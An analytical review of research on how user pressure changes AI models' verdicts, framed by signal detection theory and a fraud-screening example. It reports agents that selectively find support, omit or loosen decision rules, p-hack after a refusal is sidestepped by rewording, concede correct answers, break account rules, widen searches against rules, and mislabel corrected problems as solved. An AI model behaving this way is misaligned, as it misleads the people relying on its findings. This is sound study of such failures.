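The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% could be real, because 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest change. But even under pressure, about three-quarters of Claude Code's estimates did not significantly support the hypothesis. Its use of ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, fell from 60% to 22%, but the new methods gave much the same answers. An insurer's model that behaved like this would give the 400 claims roughly the same scores as before but still describe them as suspicious.

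If the prompt made no difference, a gap as wide as 2 against 18 would occur less than once in a million experiments, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, all 40 runs used the same dataset, hypothesis and pair of prompts. They show how reliably Claude Code reacted to this combination but provide little evidence about other tasks. The result didn't hold even for Codex, the other agent in the experiment, which barely reacted to the same instruction.

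The instruction was also blunt. An agent ordered to select favourable results is partly just obeying when it does so. Readers who knew about the instruction could discount the verdict, but it could mislead those who received only the conclusion.

### How the decision rule dropped out

A typical decision rule in Claude Code's plans was that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that under pressure, Claude Code mostly omitted such a rule rather than relaxing it. Twelve of its 20 plans under pressure gave no criterion for a verdict, and at least ten of those twelve runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

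Only three runs loosened a standard. In one, the agent adopted a new rule after seeing its results, on the grounds that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. In another, it chose a lenient count over the stricter test that its main analysis called for. In the third, it loosened the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

Rules therefore disappeared more often than they softened, but the missing rules explain little of the increase in supportive verdicts. Nine of the 20 plans had no rule under the neutral prompt, compared with 12 under pressure. Under the neutral prompt, two of the nine runs without a rule ended in support, and none of the 11 with a rule did. At those rates, the runs under pressure would have produced two or three supportive verdicts in total, far fewer than the 18 they did produce.

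Most of the change must have come later, when the agent wrote its conclusions. There were 18 supportive verdicts, so even if all 12 runs without a rule ended in support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. Only two conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, so Claude Code left its rule out of the conclusion in at least six of those eight runs. Some of those runs may have satisfied their rule anyway, but stating a rule in advance clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent will apply it.

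A reviewer who monitored the model by comparing its stated cut-offs before and after the pressure would have found three that moved. But they would have missed most of the supportive verdicts, which rested on no stated cut-off.

The lack of a decision rule doesn't by itself lead to a favourable verdict. None of Codex's 20 neutral plans contained one, yet Codex supported the hypothesis only three times. Under pressure, five Codex runs used an either-or rule, compared with one before. This rule counts the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration, the number of immigrants in a country or the rate of new arrivals, gives a significant result. Like a repeated search, it makes a positive verdict easier to reach without changing the threshold for each test.

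People's conclusions also depend on more than their results. Across the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (Pepinsky, 2026) describes a similar gap with Claude Code, which carried out tasks well but in several test cases misread basic regression results in a provocative way and seemed to be guessing what the user wanted to hear. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the pattern of sound estimates followed by unsound conclusions.

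### Pressure can also make an agent try harder

An analyst's complaint might prompt a model to read the claims more carefully, and then some of the added flags would be good ones. A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence for this. It tested earlier versions of the same two agents on 221 tasks, most of which were to reproduce a published result from the original data and code. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report that.

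When Codex could consult the published paper but was under no pressure to match it, it answered 65.4% of all tasks correctly and failed to produce an answer for 12.2%. When the researchers also told it to choose the results closest to the published ones, its accuracy rose to 74.1% and the share of tasks without an answer fell to 0.5%. The pressure seems to have made Codex work through errors that had previously stopped it.

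On the ten impossible tasks, the same instruction reduced Codex's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and Codex filled the gaps with figures from the paper. Claude Code scored 100% with neither the paper nor the pressure, 63.3% with the paper alone, and 70% with both, so the paper is enough to explain its errors. Ten tasks, each run three times, are too few for precise estimates. Still, the contrast in Codex's results suggests that demanding output can help when there is something to find and do harm when there is nothing. An insurer whose batches often contain no fraud would see that harm more often.

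### When the estimates move too

In the immigration experiment, the verdict changed under pressure even though the numbers stayed the same. Other studies have found that gentler prompts can change the numbers too.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, built an artificial dataset about hospital prices so that they would know the right answer. In their data, mergers gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. They asked 14 models to analyse the data under three prompts. One asked the model to determine the effect of mergers. Another said that the user wanted to show that hospitals raise prices after a merger, and the third said that the user wanted to show that they do not. They ran each prompt 30 times on most models.

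The user's wish changed the size of the effect that models reported, especially in the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate under the neutral prompt, but all four reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The best models' estimates generally went up when the user asked them to show a rise. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find many defensible ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach a desired answer. They accept that a helpful model might present its findings more kindly to a user who has stated a hope, but argue that the estimate should stay the same.

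Two features of the measurement limit what the study shows about lower thresholds. Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model that kept its numbers but changed its verdict would appear to have changed its estimate. This may explain some of the apparent conflict with the immigration experiment. Their main susceptibility score also relies on the request to show no rise, so their clearest evidence is of models playing down a real finding, which resembles raising a threshold.

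In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving an agent a stated belief could shift its results even without a request for a particular answer. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a persona with a view on one of four disputed questions and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents took each side of each question.

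One of the questions was again whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report positive effects, and those with an anti-immigration persona negative ones. For each percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.0 points on average. The gap between human researchers with opposing views had been 2.8 points. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

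In the logs, agents with opposite personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the following rounds, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

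Alizadeh and colleagues had also given their agents an anti-immigration belief, and saw no detectable change in the average estimate or in the verdicts. Two differences in design could explain this. They compared one belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a wider gap. They also averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues measured the single analysis that the agent selected after seeing 100. Selection can't fully explain the difference, because the averages diverged too, but an agent that repeatedly searches and looks at its results has more opportunities to favour one side. The same would be true of an agent that keeps revising its search of an insurance database.

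Most of the resulting reports looked sound. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged 40 of them from structured summaries, with three reviewers for each report. In 31 reports, at least two of the three found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed, so this figure is rough, but someone reading a single report would have had little chance of spotting the persona's influence.

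Assigning a persona to a model is different from demanding results from it. The agent played a role that included the belief, but nobody asked it for a finding or complained about a null result. The closest parallel in decision support would be a system prompt that tells a model it is an investigator who believes fraud is widespread.

### A request the agents refused and one they followed

Openly asking a model for a significant result can fail to produce one. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the two coding agents, using data from four published political science studies with null or near-null results. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below the threshold. The prompts varied in how they presented the research and how hard they pushed for significance.

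According to the summary in Balani and Panda (2026), *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked directly for significant results, they refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when the researchers reworded the request to seem like one about reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically searched alternative analyses and reported inflated estimates. They inflated estimates more when the original study's design left the analyst more choices.

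The refusals are good evidence that a plain demand doesn't always work. They are less reassuring for decision support, because ordinary demands for output rarely sound like misconduct. A fraud manager might reasonably ask a model, in familiar professional language, to be more thorough or to consider a wider range of warning signs. A safeguard that responds to the wording of a request could miss the effect of such a demand, whatever the manager intends.

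The link with analytical flexibility suggests that a model would be most likely to report weaker findings when the criteria are loose. If an insurer asks only for claims that "look unusual", a model can almost always find an argument for another one, but it has much less room to do so if the insurer defines suspicion as an invoice that exceeds the garage's price list by 30%. This is an inference, because the agents in the experiment analysed survey and political data, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for fraud.

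### Changing the tone and changing the claim

Balani and Panda removed the opportunity to search. They gave a model a finished summary of statistical results and asked it to explain what the results showed, so any change had to come from the interpretation. They wrote four summaries:

- a clear effect
- an apparent effect that was really due to the length of the responses being measured
- a clear null, with enough data to show that any effect was negligible
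- an underpowered null, with too little data to tell whether an effect existed

Each summary appeared with four framings: neutral, strictly honest, harshly critical and significance-seeking. The significance-seeking prompt instructed the model to search persistently for positive signals and make the most persuasive case for them, but did not instruct it to misstate anything. The experiment produced 480 replies, 30 for each combination of summary and framing. A second model, given the correct interpretation, then judged whether each reply had changed the factual claim or the tone.

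| Data | Significance-seeking: claim changed | Significance-seeking: tone changed | Critical: claim changed | Critical: tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 3% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Apparent effect due to length | 0% | 13% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear null | 0% | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| Underpowered null | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% |

When the data showed a clear null, the significance-seeking prompt changed the tone of 27 of the 30 reports but did not change the factual claim in any of them. The tone score counts shifts in either direction, so those 27 reports did not necessarily overstate the result. A separate check for reports that made a result sound better than the data justified flagged only 5 of all 480.

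The underpowered null produced a different error. All 30 reports changed the factual claim, but most did not announce the effect requested in the prompt. They correctly noted the small sample, then described the result as a clean or credible null, although the data could not distinguish between no effect and a missed one. An equivalent mistake in fraud screening would be to declare a batch free of fraud when half the invoices were missing. An operator would be right to complain about that empty list, because the model should have warned that it could not tell whether the batch contained fraud.

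The critical prompt had the strongest effect when the evidence was good. In 29 of 30 reports on the clear effect, the model cast doubt on a result that was large, consistent and highly significant. It cited the sample size and treated the similarity of the results across tasks as suspicious. Pressure can therefore raise a threshold as well as lower it. A hospital that tells a model to be ruthless about false alarms might also cause it to dismiss real ones.

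The apparent effect due to response length was the only pattern for which the factual claim stayed the same under every framing, across 120 reports. The summary showed that the effect failed a check, which left the model little room for interpretation. This is consistent with Asher and colleagues' finding that flexibility matters, but a single summary can't establish why the claim didn't change.

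Balani and Panda defined the tone label for reports that kept the correct conclusion, but the judge also applied it to all 29 reports that it marked as wrongly doubting the clear effect. Both labels can't be right for the same report, so the percentages separate tone from substance less clearly than they seem to. Balani and Panda also don't name the model they tested or the one that judged it, so their results can't be compared with those for Claude Code and Codex.

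A model can flag too many problems even when no one pushes it to. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) had models review excerpts from research methods, some sound and some flawed. Users who claimed confidence or authority did not induce the models to approve flawed excerpts. The models more often erred by recommending changes to sound ones, and how often they did so varied between vendors and between the consumer and developer versions of their products. A long list of flags is therefore weak evidence that demand has lowered a model's threshold, unless there is a comparable list from the same model without the demand.

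### No complaint about too few recommendations

None of these experiments includes an operator who complains that a model has recommended too few cases. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) is the closest in form. It tests models that flag signs of poor design in software by presenting the same code under differently worded prompts. It counts how often the verdict changes and how often the model wrongly agrees with a prompt that makes a false assumption about the code. Unlike such a prompt, a complaint about a short list makes no claim about any particular case. The count of changed verdicts also combines flags that appear with flags that disappear, so it can't show whether a threshold rose or fell.

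The prompts that had the largest effects were also far more specific than a complaint. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to select favourable results, and Balani and Panda asked for the most persuasive positive case. An analyst who writes that an empty list is useless doesn't specify what the model should do next. The model could reread the claims, explain why none qualified, offer the strongest of them with a warning, or add three weak ones without saying they are weak. The effect of a direct instruction to favour one side is therefore weak evidence of how often a complaint would lead a model to add weak claims without disclosing it.

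Allen and Peterson's study is closer to the insurance case, because their prompts mostly expressed a wish. The shifts they found make it plausible that a complaint could influence a capable model. But their user named the desired conclusion, and their models analysed one average effect. The insurance analyst wants more names but has no particular claimant in mind, so the model has to choose whom to accuse.

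Alizadeh and colleagues, Allen and Peterson, Miao and colleagues, and Balani and Panda also all applied the pressure before the model had given any answer, whereas an operator usually complains after an empty result. The model might stand by its first answer, or it might treat the complaint as a sign that the answer was wrong. GPT-5.4-mini often gave in when Naveed and Fain's simulated user kept arguing against its answers, but that user was disputing specific answers to factual questions. An operator who complains about an empty list is disputing every decision not to flag a claim, without giving a reason to doubt any particular one.

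## Does pressure move a model's threshold or its ability to tell cases apart?

When a model flags more cases after a complaint, the damage depends on which cases it adds. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 added 455 flags, 19 of them frauds. The model ranked the claims as well as before but went further down the ranking. If it had instead picked 455 unflagged claims at random and written a plausible reason for each, only about two would have been frauds, and its sensitivity (d') would have fallen from 2.0 to about 1.5. An operator can reverse a lowered threshold by raising it again, or limit the harm by reading only the top of the list, but neither remedy works if pressure has made the ranking worse.

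To separate these effects, a tester needs both cases where the model should give way and cases where it should not. A test that challenges only correct answers gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. Basta and colleagues challenged both correct and incorrect answers in about 23,000 conversations with seven models. The models were answering exam questions, so they were deciding whether to accept a user's answer, not whether to flag a case.

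### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

Basta and colleagues gave each model about 1,860 questions on subjects such as law, health, computing and mathematics. The model answered each question four times, and they kept only the questions on which all four answers matched. From these they took up to 150 that the model had got right and up to 150 that it had got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Giving way counts as a false alarm in the first case and a hit in the second.

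In each conversation, the user applied one kind of pressure: disagreeing plainly, claiming expertise, citing a textbook or repeating the answer. No message contained an argument, and the citations named a book without reporting its contents. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models could not look it up. Most conversations allowed up to three increasingly strong challenges, or up to five when the user kept repeating the answer.

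In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check its answer. Depending on the model, this request made it drop 0% to 21% of its correct answers and 3% to 40% of its incorrect ones. Every kind of pressure made every model drop more answers than this, so reconsidering alone can't explain the results below. The ranges in those results cover the four kinds of pressure.

| Model | Conceded to a wrong user | Conceded to a right user | Sensitivity (d') |
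|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro (OpenAI) | 3–25% | 40–83% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes (Mistral) | 53–81% | 83–92% | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | 79–96% | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 96–100% | 98–99% | too near the ceiling to estimate |

Llama ranks best of the seven on the third column alone because it accepted nearly every valid correction, but it also abandoned nearly every correct answer. The GPT-6 models accepted fewer corrections but were much better at giving way only when they should.

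### A nearly pure threshold shift in GPT-6 Luna Pro

The results for GPT-6 Luna Pro, the version of Luna that reasons more, show what happens when pressure moves the threshold and little else.

| Pressure on Luna Pro | Conceded to a wrong user | Conceded to a right user | d' | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| Claimed authority | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
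| Citation | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| Repeated insistence | 21.3% | 82.8% | 1.72 | −0.07 |

Under plain disagreement, z(0.395) is −0.27 and z(0.028) is −1.91, a gap of 1.64. Under repeated insistence, z(0.828) is 0.95 and z(0.213) is −0.80, a gap of about 1.74. The published d' values are slightly lower because Basta and colleagues applied a standard correction for rates near 0 or 1. The two d' values are well within each other's margins of error, while c fell by more than one standard deviation. Luna Pro remained about as good at telling right users from wrong ones but gave way on much weaker evidence. GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern, with d' moving from 1.64 to 1.61 and c falling from 0.92 to −0.13.

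Unequal variances could hide a change in sensitivity, and Basta and colleagues didn't test for them. However, a plot of z(H) against z(F) for Luna Pro's four rows has a slope of about 1, as equal variances would produce. Conversation length is a more serious complication, because repeated insistence gave Luna Pro up to five chances to concede and plain disagreement only three. Some of the fall in c may come from the extra chances, though an operator who complains five times gets the combined effect of the insistence and the extra chances.

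Whether this shift does harm depends on how often users are right. If they were right half the time, Luna Pro would end with the correct answer in about 68% of conversations under plain disagreement and 81% under repeated insistence. Insistence would improve its answers overall if users were right more than about 30% of the time. These figures assume that the model either keeps its answer or adopts the user's.

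Fraud is much rarer than that. If a fraud model's hit and false-alarm rates moved as Luna Pro's did, its list from the 10,000 claims would grow from about 317 names to about 2,190. The share of frauds on the list would fall from one in eight to one in 26, even though the model could tell fraudulent claims from honest ones as well as before.

### When the ability to discriminate falls too

Citations harmed the weaker models more. Compared with plain disagreement, they lowered the threshold for conceding (c) in five of the seven (both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, and the two larger Ministral models). They also lowered the ability to tell right users from wrong ones (d') in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. Ministral 8B's concessions to wrong users rose from 56% to 81%, while its concessions to right users rose only from 84% to 91%, so its d' roughly halved, from 0.85 to 0.44.

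The invented textbooks appeared only alongside wrong answers, so a model that recognised the real ones could have used the citations to judge which users were right. If models did this, citations should have raised d', but none of the seven showed a clear gain. DeepSeek gave way to 97% of wrong users who cited a book and 93% of right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

In separate conversations with a single challenge, more forceful wording increased concessions only in Ministral 14B and reduced them in the two GPT-6 models. In the longer conversations, models were most likely to concede at the first challenge in 55 of the 56 combinations of model, pressure and question set. An instruction to change answers only on checkable grounds also mostly moved the threshold rather than the models' ability to tell cases apart.

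In this experiment, d' measures only whether a model conceded more often to users who were right than to users who were mistaken, which it could do without recognising who was right. The correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, and a model may have been less sure of the answers it got wrong, even though it gave them consistently. That doubt alone could produce the difference. Such a model would concede just as readily to a mistaken user on the questions it doubts most.

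### Borderline cases and careful re-checking

The screening removed the questions on which a model's answers varied, which were 14% of the comparable questions for Luna Pro and 33% for Ministral 3B. In triage, those would be the borderline cases, which a complaint is most likely to affect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, included questions of this kind. They asked models whether the narrator's conduct in each of 240 short stories was wrong, using 21 repeated answers to measure how settled each model's view was. They then compared replies to a line of pushback with replies in the same conversation without that line. The full study covered 11 models and about 760,000 replies.

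When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's answers had been split than on those where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion changed the verdict 92 points more often on the ten stories where its answers had been most split, and 17.5 points more often on those where they had all agreed. A lowered threshold would produce this pattern, because the cases that had fallen just short of the threshold would change first. However, the stories have no agreed correct answers, so these results can't show whether the models also became worse at telling cases apart.

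On a set of arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang could score correctness, the same pressure message improved one model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and worsened another's. Under most of the civil forms of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without pressure, and most of those replies reached the right answer. It was far more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

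### Moving the threshold without an argument

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a task closer in form to flagging. Six families of open models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI system, and the prompt stated what share came from AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold (c) in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity (d') changed by an average of 0.14 across all the comparisons, in no consistent direction. But many of the models could barely do the task, so they had little sensitivity to lose.

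A stated base rate is evidence, so a model should respond to it. By Elkan's rule, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds for each text by 16. The models responded too weakly before the training that turns them into assistants, but afterwards five of the six families overreacted, moving between 1.3 and 3.9 times as far on the log-odds scale as the new base rate justified. The size of the overreaction depended on the wording, and the comparison assumes that the models' answer probabilities reflect their actual confidence. A manager who correctly tells a model that fraud has doubled might still get more extra flags than the increase justifies.

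Dong and colleagues changed models' threshold for acting directly. They asked models whether using a tool would help in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They then altered the models' internal activity to favour acting, and trained four models to imitate their own altered copies. The trained models became readier to act, but their ability to tell cases apart did not change significantly. Accuracy improved in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to.

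Across a wider group of 44 models, those that could do the task responded to whether an action would help but hardly to how much it would help. None was reliably more likely to output yes for a very helpful action than for a slightly helpful one. If a fraud model responded to the strength of evidence this way, it would have trouble ranking its strongest cases first, so an investigator would gain little from reading only the top of its list.

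*LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested three models in 168,000 trials and found that changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, shifted both the threshold and sensitivity, the ability to tell cases apart. An operator who changes the temperature along with the prompt therefore can't attribute all the new flags to a lower threshold.

### Why a verification check held

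Basta and colleagues also tested the seven models as customer-support agents under an explicit rule that allowed them to change the email address on an account only if a system message reported that the customer had entered a valid code. Unverified customers claimed authority, cited sources, said others agreed with them, or kept repeating the demand. DeepSeek, Llama, both GPT-6 models and Ministral 14B never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and never claimed to have made it. They still acted on at least 98% of requests from verified customers. No model broke the rule in the 1,260 conversations in which the customer kept repeating the demand.

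Llama abandoned nearly every correct exam answer under pressure but had a perfect record in the support task, perhaps because the tasks required different judgments. An exam question requires a model to judge whether its own reasoning was wrong, and a user's confidence can seem like a reason to think so. In the support task, the system message determined whether a code was valid, and the instructions told the agent to treat that message as authoritative, so a customer's insistence couldn't make an invalid code valid. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their stakes and wording, and all the support conversations followed one type of scenario.

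Nothing in the system blocked an unauthorised change, so the rule depended on the models obeying it. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of the 672 conversations kept after screening, and 45 of those violations came after a customer claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule but still did the job poorly, refusing half of the verified customers and falsely telling another fifth that it had made changes.

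Huyut (2026) found similar results with a simulated bank in *The Harness Is the Model*, which tested four open models in 3,120 short conversations with rules about refunds, loans and transfers. Half of the conversations included an impatient customer who threatened to move accounts, and a note telling the model that the bank judged it on customer satisfaction and sales conversion. The note resembles an operator's reward for approving requests. The violation rate rose only from 8.8% without this pressure to 9.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

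The bank models always applied the identity rule correctly, but they got only about 70% of loan-withdrawal requests right, where they had to count the days since a customer had signed. A model may keep to an explicit rule under pressure and still make mistakes because it can't apply the rule correctly. Where a rule is a simple comparison, such as checking an invoice against a price list, ordinary software can apply it and give the model a result much like the verification message.

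### How the task, the model and the pressure compare

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ease of checking an answer matters. They gave eight models 200 questions under 13 conditions, including plain repetition, fallacious arguments and emotional appeals. A user asked each question neutrally and then pushed the same answer three times. The researchers also retested two of the models with maximum reasoning. Two AI judges graded a total of 103,939 replies. The results below are for the eight models with reasoning switched off.

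| Task | Conversations ending in the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles in which one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzles that require combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy questions | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict these outcomes and measured how much worse it fitted without each factor. The full model scored 0.523. Removing the type of task lowered the score by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the kind of pressure lowered it by 0.009. The type of task mattered so much partly because the questions ranged from simple facts to life decisions. Differences between language models could matter relatively more in a deployment that handles only insurance claims. The small contribution from the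 kind of pressure fits Basta and colleagues' finding that forceful wording adds little.

Models accepted the wrong answer in 48% of conversations about the hardest puzzles, which needed 12 or 16 clues. Across all the multi-clue puzzles, they did so in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they could not. Most concessions therefore came on puzzles the model could not reliably solve. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of these puzzles and stopped accepting wrong answers on them. GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of personal choices, which reasoning cannot verify.

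To assess a suspicious insurance claim, an investigator often has to combine dates, invoices and the customer's history. More reasoning could help a model do this. But sometimes the file doesn't contain enough information for anyone to reach a conclusion, and then more reasoning may only produce a more elaborate justification for a guess.

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested more social forms of pressure on 60 models from 13 vendors. Each model went through three scripted scenes twice, and a slightly different group of 58 models later went through six more. In each scene, a user pushed over four turns for something the model should refuse, such as agreement that 5 × 9 is 54, a false doctor's note or approval of a plan to quit work and day-trade. Models gave way in 22% of conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in the later six. Newer, more capable models gave way less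 often, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 between capability and giving way.

In one scene, which resembles a request for weak findings, a student wants a methods paragraph that reports only the five of eight study sites that support the student's claims. Models gave way in just 7% of those conversations, compared with 83% when a user wanted support for leaving nursing school to run an online shop. Parikh selected the later scenes because models disagreed on them, so the rates don't estimate how often models give way in ordinary use. Resistance also counts as the right response in every scene. A model that gives way less might have better judgement or might just resist more whether or not the user is right. Without scenes in which the user is right, the results can't separate its d' from its c.

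Parikh's results also complicate the finding that the first challenge matters most. In Yang and colleagues' study, 84% of the final concessions appeared after the first push, but in Parikh's day-trading scene, every concession came on the third or fourth turn. Most of those models withdrew their warnings without endorsing the plan. A fraud model could similarly list three names as weak cases and then, after more complaints, drop the word "weak". The list would stay the same length, but the investigator would lose the information needed to discount it.

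### From conceding an answer to flagging a weak case

In Basta and colleagues' main experiment, d' measures how well a model distinguishes right users from wrong ones, whereas in fraud screening it measures how well a model distinguishes fraudulent claims from honest ones. Luna Pro's stable d' therefore doesn't show that the model would keep ranking claims well while an analyst complained. The exam user also proposed a specific answer, which the complaining analyst does not do. Huang and Zhang found that the models most easily moved by an opposing opinion were often not those most easily moved by a challenge that offered no alternative. GPT-5 mini, for instance, shifted by 38 points under a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 under a mild challenge. A low concession rate on exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to "this list is too short".

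Any test of how such a complaint affects a model would also need a control for ordinary changes in wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' medical triage advice with physicians' judgements, reports that even strong models changed their recommendations when patient descriptions varied in clinically irrelevant ways, so some of the flags that appear after a complaint might have appeared after any extra sentence.

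In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested a complaint much closer to the analyst's. An AI agent at a simulated Hong Kong asset manager had to email a quarterly update to eligible clients, and only 14 of the 415 contacts in its database qualified. A manager repeatedly complained that the agent was reaching too few people, but never named a group to add or waived a rule. When the agent's instructions stated the eligibility rules, it contacted ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs after three complaints and in 4 of 15 after six. When the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs after six complaints, and in one run it emailed 220 people.

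The comparison shows how much the written rules mattered under pressure, but not how much the complaints mattered without written rules. Voroshilov didn't test the vague instructions without complaints, and an agent that doesn't know the rules might email ineligible people anyway. When the rules were stated and there were no complaints, the agent searched only for eligible clients in all ten runs. Under sustained complaints, it dropped a rule from at least one search in each of 15 runs, though it usually decided not to email the extra people.

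Voroshilov's agent often explained why the extra contacts were ineligible, so it could still tell who qualified after widening its search. A wider search does no harm if an agent that sends emails then rejects the people who don't qualify. A decision-support model's list, however, goes to a person who may assume that everyone on it qualifies. If a fraud model gave an investigator the wider list without those explanations, the investigator would have to repeat the screening the model was supposed to do.

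## Can models say that there is nothing to report?

The insurance analyst complained about an empty list, so that model was able to report that it had found nothing. But models sometimes flag weak cases when the correct output is "none", even though no operator has asked for more. The model may be unable to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones. It may correctly find that no claim qualifies but have to reply in a form with no place for that answer. Or it may treat the request itself as a sign that the analyst wants names, and supply some. These causes need different remedies. For example, adding a "none" option to the form won't help a model that can't recognise fraud.

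Engineering offers cleaner tests than insurance claims do, because software can prove that a problem has no answer.

### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation can't exist. The sound problems make it possible to identify models that reject everything. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading agrees with this in the sound version, but in the flawed version it puts that end 2.84 mm below where it started.

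The prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and a model rejected a problem by choosing "cannot solve" or withholding an answer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Among the other models, skill at calculation poorly predicted how many flawed problems a model would reject. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

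Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 cases. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected problem and marked the original as solved. For the beam, it usually ignored the gauge reading. Software that reads only the status would miss the correction, though an engineer reading the whole reply would see it. Eight of the 12 cases involved this type of beam, where ignoring one odd reading is a natural repair, so the pattern may be less common in other problems. AI raters, not engineers, classified the replies.

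Older and smaller models failed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 made the revealing check on 14 flawed problems but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so it failed to distinguish flawed problems from sound ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. An insurer would need to distinguish a reply like that from a finding that no claim qualifies. Such a finding closes the batch, but if the model could not judge the claims, somebody still has to read them.

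### Adding a field for defects

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with a reporting field that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. A usage limit cut the comparison for Sonnet 5 to 16 pairs.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, ordinary status | Flawed problems rejected, defect field | Sound problems solved, ordinary status | Sound problems solved, defect field |
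|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The field had a drawback for every model except Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two sound problems, up from none, but most of the decline in the last column came from wrong or missing answers. Sonnet 5.5 had so little room to improve that the field made its overall performance slightly worse.

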